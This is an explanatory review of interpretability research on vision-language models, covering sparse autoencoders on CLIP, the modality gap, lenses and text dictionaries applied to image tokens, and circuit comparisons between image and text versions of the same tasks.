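Looking for concepts shared by text and images is simpler in CLIP than in Haiku, because CLIP compares the vector of a photograph directly with the vector of a sentence. If one direction in their shared space stood for surfboards, a sparse autoencoder trained on both kinds of vector could learn a single feature that fires for photographs of surfboards and for captions about them. Sparse autoencoders often learn two features instead, one for each modality. This may reflect how CLIP stores concepts, or only how sparse autoencoders learn.

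### What CLIP's training rewards

Write sᵢⱼ for the cosine similarity between image i and caption j in a training batch. The loss for image i is

−ln [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)], with j running over every caption in the batch

where τ is a positive number that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Every caption has a matching loss over the images, and training reduces the average of them all.

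Suppose a batch has two captions, τ is 0.1, and an image has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with the other. The fraction in brackets is e³/(e³ + e²), about 0.73. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 would give the same fraction, because the loss depends only on the differences between the similarities. The loss pushes the two encoders to represent the same concepts, since the vector for a photograph of a surfboard has to match captions about surfboards better than captions about trains. It does much less to push images and captions close together.

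### Neurons that respond to several forms of one subject

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues described neurons in CLIP's image encoder that responded to photographs, drawings and written names of the same subject. The image encoder receives a written name as pixels, just as it receives a drawing. The text encoder, which receives names as tokens, plays no part in these responses. This early work therefore shows that CLIP can connect very different pictures of one subject, including pictures of words, but it doesn't show that images and captions share concepts.

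For images and captions, the statement that CLIP has a shared concept could mean three different things:

- information about the concept is present in both kinds of vector;
- the same direction encodes it in both;
- the model uses it in the same way in both.

CLIP's success at matching images with captions is good evidence that many concepts are present in both modalities. It is harder to determine whether a concept lies along the same direction in both, and whether the model relies on that direction in both, since a model can use a shared direction in only one modality.

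### The modality gap

In 2022, Liang and colleagues described the modality gap in CLIP as a separation of image vectors and text vectors into two cones pointing in different directions. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, measured the gap as the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector, where every individual vector has length one. For the smaller of the two original CLIP models they studied, the distance was 0.72 on captioned images from the web. Yet in batches of 256 matching pairs, the closest match was the right one 97% of the time.

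Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. One proposal is a cone effect, in which a network tends to produce vectors within a narrow cone, so two encoders with different starting weights would probably begin with different cones. Others attribute the gap to mismatched pairs in the training data or to the contrastive loss. The arithmetic above shows how the loss could let a gap persist. If every image vector contains an extra component h, every text vector contains −h, and h is at right angles to everything else, then every similarity falls by the same amount, ‖h‖², and the loss doesn't change, apart from the effect of rescaling the vectors to length one.

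A gap may also be useful. Dhimoïla and colleagues cite work by Jiang and colleagues in which each encoder needed some information specific to its own modality to perform well on that modality alone.

### Dictionaries trained on both kinds of vector

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, studied CLIP, two similar models, SigLIP and SigLIP2, and AIMv2, which learns by predicting its input piece by piece. They ran captioned photographs from the COCO dataset through each model and collected 600,000 vectors. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the image and text vectors together, using a version that sets all but the largest activations in each batch to zero.

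To see which modality a feature responds to, they gave it a score:

modality score = (average activation on images) / (average activation on images + average activation on text)

A feature with an average activation of 0.09 on images and 0.01 on captions would score 0.9. In all four models, most scores were near 0 or near 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. When each feature was weighted by its average activation (its "energy"), nearly all the weight fell on features that fire for only one modality.

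This split doesn't seem to depend on a single training run. Across five dictionaries trained on SigLIP2 from different random starts, the average similarity between matched features was only 0.16, but it was 0.92 among the 512 of 4,096 features that accounted for about 99% of the energy. Most of the unstable features were rare, such as one for yaks. Papadimitriou and colleagues also varied the training data from five images per text to five texts per image. This changed how many features each modality got, but the most energetic features remained similar.

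If most features belong to one modality, how does CLIP match images with captions? Papadimitriou and colleagues looked at pairs of features. For an image feature i and a text feature j, the bridge score is

Bᵢⱼ = (average of zᵢz′ⱼ over matching pairs) × (dᵢ·dⱼ)

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i on the image, z′ⱼ is the activation of feature j on its caption, and dᵢ and dⱼ are the features' directions. Suppose an image feature for surfboards and a text feature for surfing both fire on 2% of matching pairs, with activations of 0.5 and 0.4, and their directions have a cosine of 0.6. Their score is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.0024.

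The score is easier to interpret in terms of the similarity that CLIP computes. If x̂ and ŷ are the dictionary's reconstructions of an image and its caption, then, leaving out constant terms,

x̂·ŷ = Σᵢⱼ zᵢz′ⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ)

All the bridge scores therefore add up to the average similarity between reconstructed images and their captions. Two features at an angle of 53 degrees contribute 0.6 times as much as a single shared feature with the same activations would. CLIP compares images and captions only by their dot product, so a photo of a surfboard can match its caption without any shared feature. One image feature can also connect to many text features, as the surfboard feature did, with high bridge scores for a group of text features for related descriptions.

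A pair of features can have a high bridge score without helping CLIP pick the right caption. The score is averaged only over matching images and captions, so two features that fire on nearly everything could have a high score while raising the similarity of wrong captions just as much.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also tested whether each feature's direction could be used to distinguish images from text. Many of the most energetic features separated the two almost perfectly, but a substantial number, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, had accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. A feature whose direction separates the modalities poorly can still fire for only one of them because of the cutoff. If photographs of surfboards reach 0.30 along a direction, captions about surfboards reach 0.20, and the cutoff is 0.25, the feature fires only for photographs. Most other images and captions are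 near zero along that direction, so it can't reliably distinguish them.

Papadimitriou and colleagues take this as a sign that many single-modality features encode meaning common to both modalities. That is possible, but a feature can be bad at telling images from captions without encoding a shared concept. If a feature responded only to pictures of yaks, and the word "yak" had an entirely different direction, the feature would still not distinguish most images from most captions, because few images show yaks.

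### A toy case in two dimensions

Suppose the first coordinate of a vector stands for a concept and the second is 1 for every image and −1 for every caption. The vectors of an image, (1, 1), and its caption, (1, −1), contain the same amount of the concept, but their cosine is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. A dictionary with one active feature per input could reconstruct them in either of these ways:

| Dictionary | Image becomes | Caption becomes | Squared length lost |
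|---|---|---|---|
| One shared feature along (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Half |
| Two features, along (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | None |

Training for good reconstruction favours the second dictionary, even though the concept has a single direction. In this case, subtracting each modality's average before training would remove the second coordinate and make the two vectors identical.

Allowing two active features per input would also solve the problem. The dictionary could then have one feature per concept, plus one that marks images along (0, 1) and one that marks captions along (0, −1). For 1,000 concepts, this takes 1,002 features instead of 2,000. Real dictionaries often allow 20 or more active features per input, which leaves plenty of room for a marker.

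Training may still not find the more efficient solution. Dhimoïla and colleagues created artificial image and text vectors in which shared concepts had almost exactly the same direction in both modalities. The vectors also contained strong features that appeared in only one modality. An ordinary sparse autoencoder reconstructed these vectors almost perfectly but learned single-modality features that weren't in the data. The average similarity between its features' activations and the true ones was only 0.29. So learning separate image and text features for a concept doesn't prove that the model itself uses two directions.

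### Is the split only an offset?

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that a concept's image and text directions really do differ. For CLIP and three similar models, they trained one sparse autoencoder on image vectors and another on text vectors. To find features for the same concept, they looked for pairs, one from each autoencoder, whose activations rose and fell together across matching images and captions. They measured the distance between the paired features' directions as one minus their cosine similarity.

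An image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42. A pair that responded to policemen had a distance of 0.50. More strongly correlated features tended to be closer, but even pairs with correlations of 0.8 or more were typically some distance apart. Larger versions of the models showed the same pattern.

This would make it useful for a dictionary to split a concept into separate image and text features. If the image and text directions have cosine ρ, a single feature halfway between them loses (1 − ρ)/2 of the squared length in each modality. When ρ = 0, the loss is one half, as in the toy case. For baseball, ρ is 0.58, so the loss is 21%.

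The distances could still come partly from an offset. Each autoencoder has its own constant terms, which can absorb the average of its modality, but nothing forces them to do so. Let u be the true shared direction and h the direction of the offset, both of length one and at right angles. If some of the offset leaks into the learned features, they become u + ah for images and u − ah for text, and their cosine is

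(1 − a²) / (1 + a²)

With a = 0.515, the distance is already 0.42, the same as for baseball. A simple control would be to subtract each modality's average before training the autoencoders and then measure the distances again, but Lee and colleagues don't report doing this.

They also prove that if there is any modality gap, at least one concept must have different directions for images and captions. The proof assumes that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts in the same amounts, with no separate offset. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so the proof doesn't establish whether this is true of CLIP.

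Dhimoïla and colleagues tested the offset explanation more directly by shifting the image and text vectors so that their averages matched. They then measured the distance from each image and each caption to its tenth-nearest image. The captions were still clearly farther away, so a constant offset doesn't explain the whole gap between the modalities. The remaining difference could come from information that only one modality has, such as poor cropping in photographs or patterns of names in text, so it doesn't show that "baseball" has two directions. It is still uncertain how far the image and text directions for a single concept differ.

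### Dictionaries designed for two modalities

Dhimoïla and colleagues tried to obtain shared features by changing how the dictionary is trained. Their Iso-Energy assumption is that a shared concept should have the same average squared activation on images and on text. They add a small reward for making the activations on an image similar to those on its caption. A reward weight below about 0.0001 had almost no effect on CLIP, while a weight above 0.001 led the dictionary to learn features that were always active, which make any two inputs look alike.

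On the artificial data with shared directions, the reward raised the match with the true activations from 0.29 to 0.52. When the directions differed between modalities, it had almost no effect, so at this strength it didn't seem to create shared concepts that weren't in the data. On the smaller CLIP model, the reward lowered explained variance from 86% to 84%.

The new dictionary was quite different from the one that Papadimitriou and colleagues described. Most of its features were active in both modalities, and a few very strong single-modality features acted much like the markers in the toy case. Part of this difference comes from the definition of "shared". Dhimoïla and colleagues counted a feature as shared if images supplied between 5% and 95% of its energy, so a feature with nine times as much energy on images as on text would qualify.

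They also compared the bridge scores of pairs that included at least one shared feature with those of pairs that included none. For the smaller CLIP model, the ratio rose from 0.33 to 4.23 with the reward. For the other five models, it rose by a factor of about 1.6 to 4. How split CLIP's concepts appear also depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. The 0.33 came from one that picks features one at a time, each time subtracting what it has already explained. Another common type, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations, reached 1.98 without the reward. In a larger comparison with 50 active features, the type that Papadimitriou and colleagues used reached 2.71 without the reward, about the same as the new method's 2.69.

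Kaushik and colleagues (2026) used a different penalty. For each feature, it takes the square root of the squared activation on the image plus the squared activation on its caption, then sums the results. The penalty is √2, about 1.41, if one feature has an activation of 1 on both, and 2 if one feature has an activation of 1 on the image and a different feature has an activation of 1 on the caption. This favors shared features, but according to Lee and colleagues' analysis, if the penalty is too large, switching every feature off can give the lowest training loss.

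Lee and colleagues argue that such methods reconstruct less accurately because they force two directions into one feature. They instead keep separate autoencoders for images and text, and use matching image-text pairs to find the best one-to-one assignment between the two sets of features. This only renumbers the text features, so the directions and the reconstruction stay the same.

The table compares the methods on the smaller CLIP model, with the same total number of parameters for each. The two retrieval columns give the percentage of searches in which the first result was correct when images and captions were compared using only their feature activations. The last column gives the accuracy of matching ImageNet photographs to their class names.

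| Dictionary | Reconstruction error | Image to caption | Caption to image | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, no penalty | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| Shared, Iso-Energy reward | 0.091 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| Shared, Kaushik penalty | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6 |
| Separate, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Separate, then matched | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

Matching separate dictionaries gave much better retrieval without worsening reconstruction, but its lead over the next best method depended on the model. Image-to-caption retrieval was 21.0% versus 10.1% with the smaller of two models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and 27.4% versus 27.1% with the larger. The Kaushik penalty gave the best ImageNet accuracy for every model. The comparison may be unfair to the Iso-Energy reward, since Lee and colleagues added it to a different type of autoencoder than Dhimoïla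 and colleagues used.

All these dictionaries lose much of what CLIP can do. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured about 60% on ImageNet for the same model's original vectors, more than twice the best result in the table.

Good retrieval after matching is evidence that the same concepts are present in both modalities, but it also reveals little about whether CLIP uses one direction for a concept. The matching relies only on activations that occur together, so the image and text vectors don't have to share a space. In principle, it could pair features from an unrelated image model and language model.

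In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) worked on another weakness, which is that a feature for a park bench may also fire on patches of grass. They studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an adapter model, so their results don't directly concern CLIP. They grouped neighbouring image patches that attend to one another and added penalties that encourage a feature to cover one whole group and avoid the others. In layer 15, the average overlap between features and meaningful image regions rose from 0.516 to 0.594, while the dictionary still explained over 99% of the variance.

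The proportion of features with consistent explanations for images and text rose by 4.3% in layer 5, even though the penalties applied only to image tokens. Some of the apparent disagreement between modalities may therefore come from untidy visual features. Language models wrote and compared the explanations, so the increase depends partly on their judgement.

### Whether CLIP uses a concept alike in both modalities

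A feature can respond to both photographs and captions without having much effect on which ones CLIP matches. Testing a feature's effect requires an intervention. CLIP uses its final vectors only to compute similarities, so a researcher can change them and check whether the correct matches still rank first.

Dhimoïla and colleagues removed all the single-modality features from their reconstructed vectors, which almost closed the modality gap. Removal hardly affected retrieval in five of the six models they studied, with scores for the loss in accuracy between −0.006 and 0.021. The smaller CLIP model scored 0.125, so their summary that removal doesn't harm performance is too strong in that case. They also tested reconstructions rather than the original vectors, and this model's reconstructions lack about 16% of the variance. Still, the test is better evidence than bridge scores about which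 features the models use, because the remaining features could do most of the matching on their own.

They also used the shared features to modify image searches with text. To find an image of a sapphire starting from a photograph of a ruby, one can add the text vector for "is not red but blue" to the photograph's vector. The sum usually lies far from any real image vector because the text vector adds features specific to text. Keeping only the text vector's shared features moved the sum closer to real image vectors in all six models without reducing retrieval accuracy. This suggests that a change described in words can be applied to an image vector through directions that images and text share.

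Lee and colleagues tried something similar with the 80 kinds of object in COCO. For each kind, they used captions to choose a text feature, then added the direction of its matched image feature to the vectors of 100 photographs without the object. The images nearest to the resulting vectors contained the object more often than with the other methods. This shows that the matching found a suitable image direction and that the direction works among images. But they compared the resulting vectors only with other images, so the experiment doesn't test whether captions use the concept in the same way. A closer test would remove the surfboard concept from image vectors and, separately, from caption vectors, and compare how much the similarities change.

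Even equal effects would show only that the two encoders produce compatible outputs. The encoders share no weights, so the circuit that recognises a surfboard in a photograph has no components in common with the circuit that processes the word. CLIP combines the two only at the end, when it multiplies their output vectors. In adapter models, by contrast, image tokens and words pass through the same layers of a language model.

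## Reading images inside a language model with tools made for text

Researchers have tools for interpreting how a language model represents text, including sparse autoencoders with thousands of labelled features. If the image tokens in an adapter model such as LLaVA were similar enough to word tokens, the same tools would work on images. Lin and colleagues concluded in their 2025 survey that interpretability methods for language models extend to multimodal models "with moderate adjustments", particularly when researchers treat visual and textual inputs similarly. However, they thought that explaining image vectors in terms people can understand would need new methods.

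### The logit lens

A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced one of the simplest of these tools, the logit lens, in 2020. A transformer normally applies its unembedding matrix U only after the last layer. The logit lens applies it earlier:

logits at layer l = U · norm(xˡ)

Here xˡ is the residual stream at one position after layer l, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The words with the highest logits serve as a description of the vector. On text, these words show how the model's prediction develops from layer to layer.

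An image token need not correspond to any word. A text token starts as an entry in the model's embedding table, whereas an image token comes out of the adapter and can lie anywhere in the embedding space. Adapter training usually scores the model only on the words of its caption or answer, so its predictions at image positions don't affect the loss. Later positions can still use the image token because attention heads read it through their own matrices rather than the unembedding matrix. Many patches also show something with no one-word name, such as the edge of a roof against the sky.

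The logit lens can return a sensible-looking word that is still misleading. When a picture contained the printed word "couch", it returned "potato" for that patch, apparently because the language model was predicting the next word, as it does for text. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) use this example in *LATENTLENS* to argue that image tokens should be compared with something other than the vocabulary.

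### Comparing image tokens with words in context

LatentLens compares image tokens with words that appear in sentences. Krojer and colleagues ran 2.99 million captions from Visual Genome, a collection of described photographs, through the language model without any images, and stored the words' vectors at eight layers. To describe an image token, they look for the stored vectors, from any of those layers, with the highest cosine similarity to it. One patch of a building was closest to the word "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories.

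They tested this on 15 models. They built nine by combining three language models with three image encoders and training only the adapter. The other six were existing models. GPT-5 judged each token using the five closest words and the picture, with the patch and its eight neighbours marked. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word described something in the marked area, something related to it, or something elsewhere in the picture. The table gives the averages over all the models and layers tested, including those for an older method that uses the input embeddings.

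| Method | Compares the image token with | Interpretable tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Output vocabulary | 24% |
| Embedding lens | Input vocabulary | 32% |
| LatentLens | Words in captions, at several layers | 68% |

The logit lens did much better in late layers, reaching 60–80% in the models built on the language model OLMo, but it stayed below 25% in the early layers of all nine controlled models. LatentLens reached 86% on Molmo-7B, but only 33–35% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Size alone doesn't explain the drop, because LatentLens reached 78% on the larger Molmo-72B.

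The judge agreed fairly well with human raters, but the standard was lenient. Captions also mostly name visible things, so a word from a caption is more likely to match a photograph than a word fragment or punctuation mark from a vocabulary. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of captions may have influenced the results. In three of the models, LatentLens scored 72% with all of the stored vectors and still scored 58% with a thousandth of them. The judge must therefore accept rather coarse descriptions, so the 68% is a poor measure of how much of each image token the words capture.

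Tokens from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, were about as interpretable as those from CLIP, which is harder to attribute to the judge. CLIP's training on captions therefore can't be the only reason the tokens resemble words, although the adapter was trained on captions in every case.

A lens always returns the words closest to a vector, even when none of them is close. Suppose "dog" has the direction (1, 0, 0), "cat" has the direction (0, 1, 0), and no word uses the third coordinate. An image token (0.6, 0, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6 with "dog" and 0 with "cat", so the lens returns "dog". It returns the same word with the same score for (0.6, 0, −0.8), although the two tokens have opposite values on the third coordinate, which accounts for 64% of each vector's squared length. If that coordinate records whether the dog is on the left or the right, the model could use it to answer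 a question about position, but the lens's output would not show it.

A sparse autoencoder also describes a vector in terms learned from text, but it has the advantage that subtracting its reconstruction from the original vector shows how much the description leaves out.

### Text features that respond to pictures

The best-known evidence that text features carry over to images comes from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the residual stream in the middle of the model. They trained the autoencoders only on text, but they report that the features generalised to images. Anthropic's summary of the work describes features for cities, people and chemical elements that respond to pictures of them as well as to their names in many languages.

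Nothing in the autoencoder's training rewarded a feature for firing on a photograph, so this result suggests that the model itself represents some pictures and words along similar directions. Those features may not be specific to the concepts they are named after, however. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly. It claims that when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the input usually has nothing to do with the bridge. The same could be true of photographs. To find out, a researcher would have to count how often such a feature fires on a large, varied set of images, including pictures of other bridges.

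The Claude result also does not show how much of an image the text features describe. A feature for San Francisco could fire on a photograph of the city even if the autoencoder failed to reconstruct most of the activation.

Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied drawings that reach the model as text. They used ASCII art, which is made of typed characters, and SVG, which is code that describes a drawing as a list of shapes. After removing any comments that named the parts of a drawing, they found features in Claude models from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5 that respond both to prose about eyes and to the parts that stand for eyes.

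These features depend on context. An @ sign activates the eye feature when it follows a few lines that outline a head, but not by itself. When the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the rest of the face, the activation disappeared. When they moved the mouth away from the eyes in the code for a drawing of a dog, a mouth feature responded most strongly to a red collar.

The features also affect what the model draws. Tarng and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiling face, asked for a similar one, and steered the model with features they had found by looking at ordinary sentences. Steering against a "say smile" feature produced a frown, and steering towards a "say cat" feature added ears and whiskers.

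Tarng and colleagues call the features "cross-modal", but SVG and ASCII drawings are text. The model receives them as ordinary tokens, without an image encoder, and its training data probably included many SVG files with labelled parts. The experiments are good evidence that one feature can respond to very different kinds of text, though the researchers ask readers to treat them as preliminary. The experiments don't show how the same features would respond to pixels.

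### A text dictionary applied to every layer

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, measured how well image tokens matched text features at each layer. They connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model with 26 layers, and trained only a linear adapter between the two. Because the language model never changed, sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained for the Gemma 2 family using text still fitted it. Any change in how well the autoencoders described image tokens therefore had to come from the images.

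For each layer, Venhoff and colleagues calculated E, the average squared reconstruction error over image tokens, and the fraction of features that were active. They compared both with the results for text, including versions of the examples in which a written answer replaced the picture. For a third measure, they removed features that fire on more than 5% of the images or more than 0.5% of the text used to generate the feature descriptions. They then took the three most active remaining features for each image and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions strongly matched something in the picture.

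All three measures converged around layer 18. Before that, the error was higher, more features were active at once, and their descriptions matched the pictures less often. If image tokens start to resemble text only this late, too few layers may remain for the model to use its stored information about the things in the picture.

It isn't clear what the poor match in the earlier layers means. The image tokens may contain information that the text dictionary has no features for, or they may just be longer vectors, which would raise the error E. If a dictionary fails to reconstruct a tenth of a vector's squared length, E is 0.1 for a vector of length 1 and 10 for a vector of length 10. The number of active features doesn't scale with squared length in this way, but longer vectors can also push more features above their thresholds.

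LatentLens suggests a third explanation. In many of the models Krojer and colleagues studied, image tokens in the first layers were most similar to text from the middle layers. With OLMo and the image encoder SigLIP, for example, most of the closest matches for image tokens at the input came from layer 8. Venhoff and colleagues always used the dictionary from the same layer as the image token. A token that looks like layer-8 text would fit a layer-1 dictionary poorly, even if every part of it had a counterpart in text. A simple way to test this explanation would be to apply the later dictionaries to the early image tokens.

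*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) also suggests that the gap can be small. It starts with dictionaries trained on text activations from Llama 3.1 8B and continues training them on activations from LLaVA-MORE, an adapter model built on Llama. The text dictionaries had slightly higher error in the first layers, but they adapted very quickly and were a much better starting point than random weights. The experiment measured error as a share of total variance, so vector length matters less. However, a dictionary adapted to images is no longer purely a text tool, and its features may need new labels. The same is true of transcoders trained on images and text together.

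### Concepts described by images and words

In *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) learn a small dictionary for a single word instead of borrowing one. Their main experiments used DePALM, which connects a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen 32-layer language model and turns each image into only 10 tokens.

For the word "dog", they collected images that the model captioned with that word and whose human captions also contained it. From each one they took the residual stream at the position where the model produces "dog", at layer 31. With 3,693 images, this gives a matrix Z with 3,693 columns, which they approximate as

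Z ≈ UV, with every entry of V at least zero and most of them close to zero

Each of the 20 columns of U is a concept, and V gives how active each concept is for each image. The researchers describe a concept by showing the five images that activate it most and by using the logit lens to turn its vector into words. The concepts for "dog" included black dogs, long hair, puppies, dogs with cats, and hot dogs.

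The words and images for a concept usually agreed. Parekh and colleagues measured this on new images by using CLIP to score how well the words of the most active concept matched the picture. The average score for "dog" was 0.61, compared with 0.52 for random words and 0.78 for human captions. Results were similar when they replaced the CLIP encoder with one trained without captions, so the agreement doesn't depend on using CLIP both to encode the images and to score the words.

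Some concepts were more reliable than others. The test images were labelled by hand to check how often a strongly active concept was actually present. The rate was 100% for hot dogs and 93% for black dogs, but only 50% for bulldogs, because that concept also responded to toy dogs.

These vectors come from a position where the model is about to write a word, so it isn't surprising that they translate well into words. Two other results are more informative about images. First, in early layers, the words assigned to a concept fitted its images no better than random words did, and they improved only around layers 20 to 25. Second, the concepts separated the images well before those layers, so a concept's images were a usable description of it even where its words were not. For example, photographs of similar dogs could activate the same concept while its words made no sense.

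Parekh and colleagues also applied the method to image tokens, using only the 1,752 of 3,693 images in which the logit lens decoded at least one token as "dog" after the final layer. The resulting concepts resembled the earlier ones, but selecting images this way makes a resemblance to text likely. The model also wrote "dog" in its captions for the excluded images, and it could learn what was in each picture only from the 10 image tokens. So for more than half of the images, the tokens almost certainly contained the information even though none had "dog" as its top word.

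### When the question changes the image

All these methods treat an image token as a description of part of a picture. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, show that the token can also depend on the question. They studied Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, two adapter models that accept text before the image. In these language models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a question can affect the image tokens only if it comes before them.

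Song and colleagues showed the models simple pictures of coloured shapes and asked questions such as "What shapes are above the green square?" They trained a linear classifier to tell from a shape's image tokens whether the question was about that shape. Accuracy was near 50%, the level expected from guessing, in the first layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. When the text described the shapes without asking a question, accuracy stayed near 50% in every layer, so mentioning a shape was not enough for the classifier to identify it.

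To test whether the models use this signal, the researchers compared a shape's activations when it was relevant to the question with its activations when it wasn't. They averaged the differences over many images to get a direction that represents relevance. Adding this direction to the activations for a blue cross could make Qwen2.5-VL count two green shapes where there was only one. Such changes succeeded about 60% of the time for counting and nearly always for some other tasks. Random directions of the same length did worse. A direction learned from the drawings also worked on a set of 100 photographs, and directions usually transferred between kinds of question.

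Asking about shape also increased the image tokens' activations along directions for shapes, and asking about colour did the same for colours. When Song and colleagues froze the relevant object's tokens partway through the network, the model's preference for the right answer weakened. This is weaker evidence than the steering results, because freezing the tokens also prevents any other changes the later layers would make to them.

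A text lens could easily miss the relevance signal, because "blue cross" describes the patch equally well whether or not the question is about it. Song and colleagues found the signal by comparing image activations with each other, so they didn't need to know whether it resembled a word. But they had to compare the same image under two different questions, which requires some idea of what to look for.

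### How moderate the adjustments are

Lin and colleagues are largely right about the calculations. Krojer and colleagues changed only the vectors they compared image tokens with, and Venhoff and colleagues used text dictionaries unchanged. Linear classifiers and steering also needed no special version for images.

Their condition that visual and textual inputs can be treated similarly is harder to meet. It seems reasonable in the later layers of the models tested so far, where text features and even single words often match the image. In the early layers, a researcher who uses a text tool without checking it against images could conclude that an image token is meaningless when the tool only lacks a word for it. The survey was therefore right to make an exception for describing image vectors, although LatentLens has shown that better comparisons with text can reveal more than the logit lens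 suggested.

Lin and colleagues also note that textual explanations had mostly covered simple concepts such as colour and location, and that it was unclear whether they would work for abstract ones. Their survey leaves out models that both understand and generate images because they knew of no mechanistic studies of such models.

The most important missing evidence is how models use the part of an image token that doesn't resemble text. Krojer and colleagues say they haven't studied whether the meanings LatentLens finds affect a model's answers. One could test this part's role by replacing every image token with its reconstruction from a text dictionary and comparing the model's answers to the same questions. If the model could still name the objects in a picture but could no longer count them or identify which was on the left, the information about number and position would have been in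 the part the dictionary left out.

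## The same question asked in pictures and in words

A model that reads both text and images can count the bananas in a list of words or in a picture. To find out whether it uses the same circuit for both, a researcher has to search for a circuit in each modality, which requires counterfactual inputs. Swapping a name in a sentence is easy, but editing a photograph so that only the answer changes is much harder.

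### From noise to matched pictures

At first, researchers avoided the problem by corrupting the image. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) adapted causal tracing to BLIP, a model that answers questions about images. BLIP's image encoder turns an image into 577 vectors. A question encoder uses these vectors through cross-attention, in which text positions attend to image positions, and a decoder produces the answer.

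Palit and colleagues chose questions about colour because BLIP answered 80% of them correctly. They multiplied the image vectors by random noise, which made the answer wrong, then restored one activation at a time from the run without noise. They measured how much of the right answer's lost probability each restoration recovered.

Across 200 questions, patching had a large effect only in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the decoder. Palit and colleagues suggested that the image might not matter to the text until these final layers, or that the final layers might override the earlier ones. The noise could also have produced this pattern, because the image stays damaged throughout the patched run, so later layers keep reading from it and may undo the patch's effect.

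*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) tested a more realistic kind of change in the same model. It used pairs of photographs whose labels differ in one element, such as "puppy, lying, grass" and "goat, lying, grass", and had the model choose between the two animals. Other pairs differed in an object's state or a facial expression. Both pictures in a pair are ordinary photographs, so patching between them keeps the model's activations similar to those it normally produces.

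With these pairs, the early and middle MLP layers mattered, whereas noise highlighted only the last one. Golovanevsky and colleagues got a very similar pattern when they used an image generator to repaint part of a photograph, so the result doesn't seem to depend on how they made the pairs. They also point out that middle layers matter in studies of text, but this is weaker support because the question is whether models process images and text alike.

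Swapping photographs still changes more than swapping a word, because two photographs of animals on grass also differ in the grass, the light and the animal's pose. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that image encoders are robust to such differences, but patching still transfers them along with the animal.

Editing a single picture gives better control. *V-SEAM* (2025) describes edits to objects, attributes and relations for this purpose. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) uses pairs of images that are meant to differ in a marked region. In three models, patching the image tokens over that region recovered a substantial part of the effect in early layers, but usually not all of it. Some of the rest may be in tokens outside the region, because an image encoder mixes information between patches before the language model receives it.

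Golovanevsky and colleagues also compared the attention heads that mattered when they changed the picture with those that mattered when they changed the answer options. In LLaVA, seven heads mattered in both cases across all their datasets, 12 only for pictures and two only for text. This suggests that the model reuses some heads. But the two changes test different things, since one alters what the picture shows and the other alters which words the model can choose from.

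### Five tasks in two forms

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, made a closer comparison by presenting the same kind of information as either text or a picture and asking the same question about it. They looked for a circuit in each case, which the 2025 survey by Lin and colleagues had called an open problem for multimodal models. They used five tasks:

| Task | Text version | Picture version | Question |
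|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | List of seven objects | Generated image of objects | How many of one kind? |
| Arithmetic | A typed calculation | A calculation printed on a white background | What is the result? |
| Colour ordering | Description of four coloured objects | Computer-generated scene with four objects | What colour is, say, the third from the left? |
| Factual recall | Name of an athlete, musician or landmark | Photograph of the person or landmark | Which sport, instrument or country? |
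| Sentiment | Description of a scene | Image generated from a description | Happy, sad or neutral? |

Three adapter models, Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, averaged about 81% accuracy on text and 68% on pictures across the 15 combinations of model and task. The gap varied widely. Gemma did 30 percentage points worse on pictures in the colour task, while Pixtral did better on pictures in both counting and colour ordering.

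Nikankin and colleagues divided each prompt into data positions (the words or image tokens that contain the information), query positions (the question) and the answer position (the last token, from which the model predicts its answer). Each unit of a circuit was an attention head or an MLP neuron at a particular position. The researchers scored these units by attribution patching with integrated gradients and kept the smallest circuit whose faithfulness exceeded 80%.

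The counterfactual for each prompt was a random prompt from the same task with a different answer. In the text versions, templates kept the same type of token at each position. Pictures have no such template, so a patch that shows part of a banana in one image may show the table in another. The counterfactual for a photograph of a landmark was a photograph of a different landmark. The comparisons used to find the picture circuits were therefore much looser than the one between the puppy and the goat.

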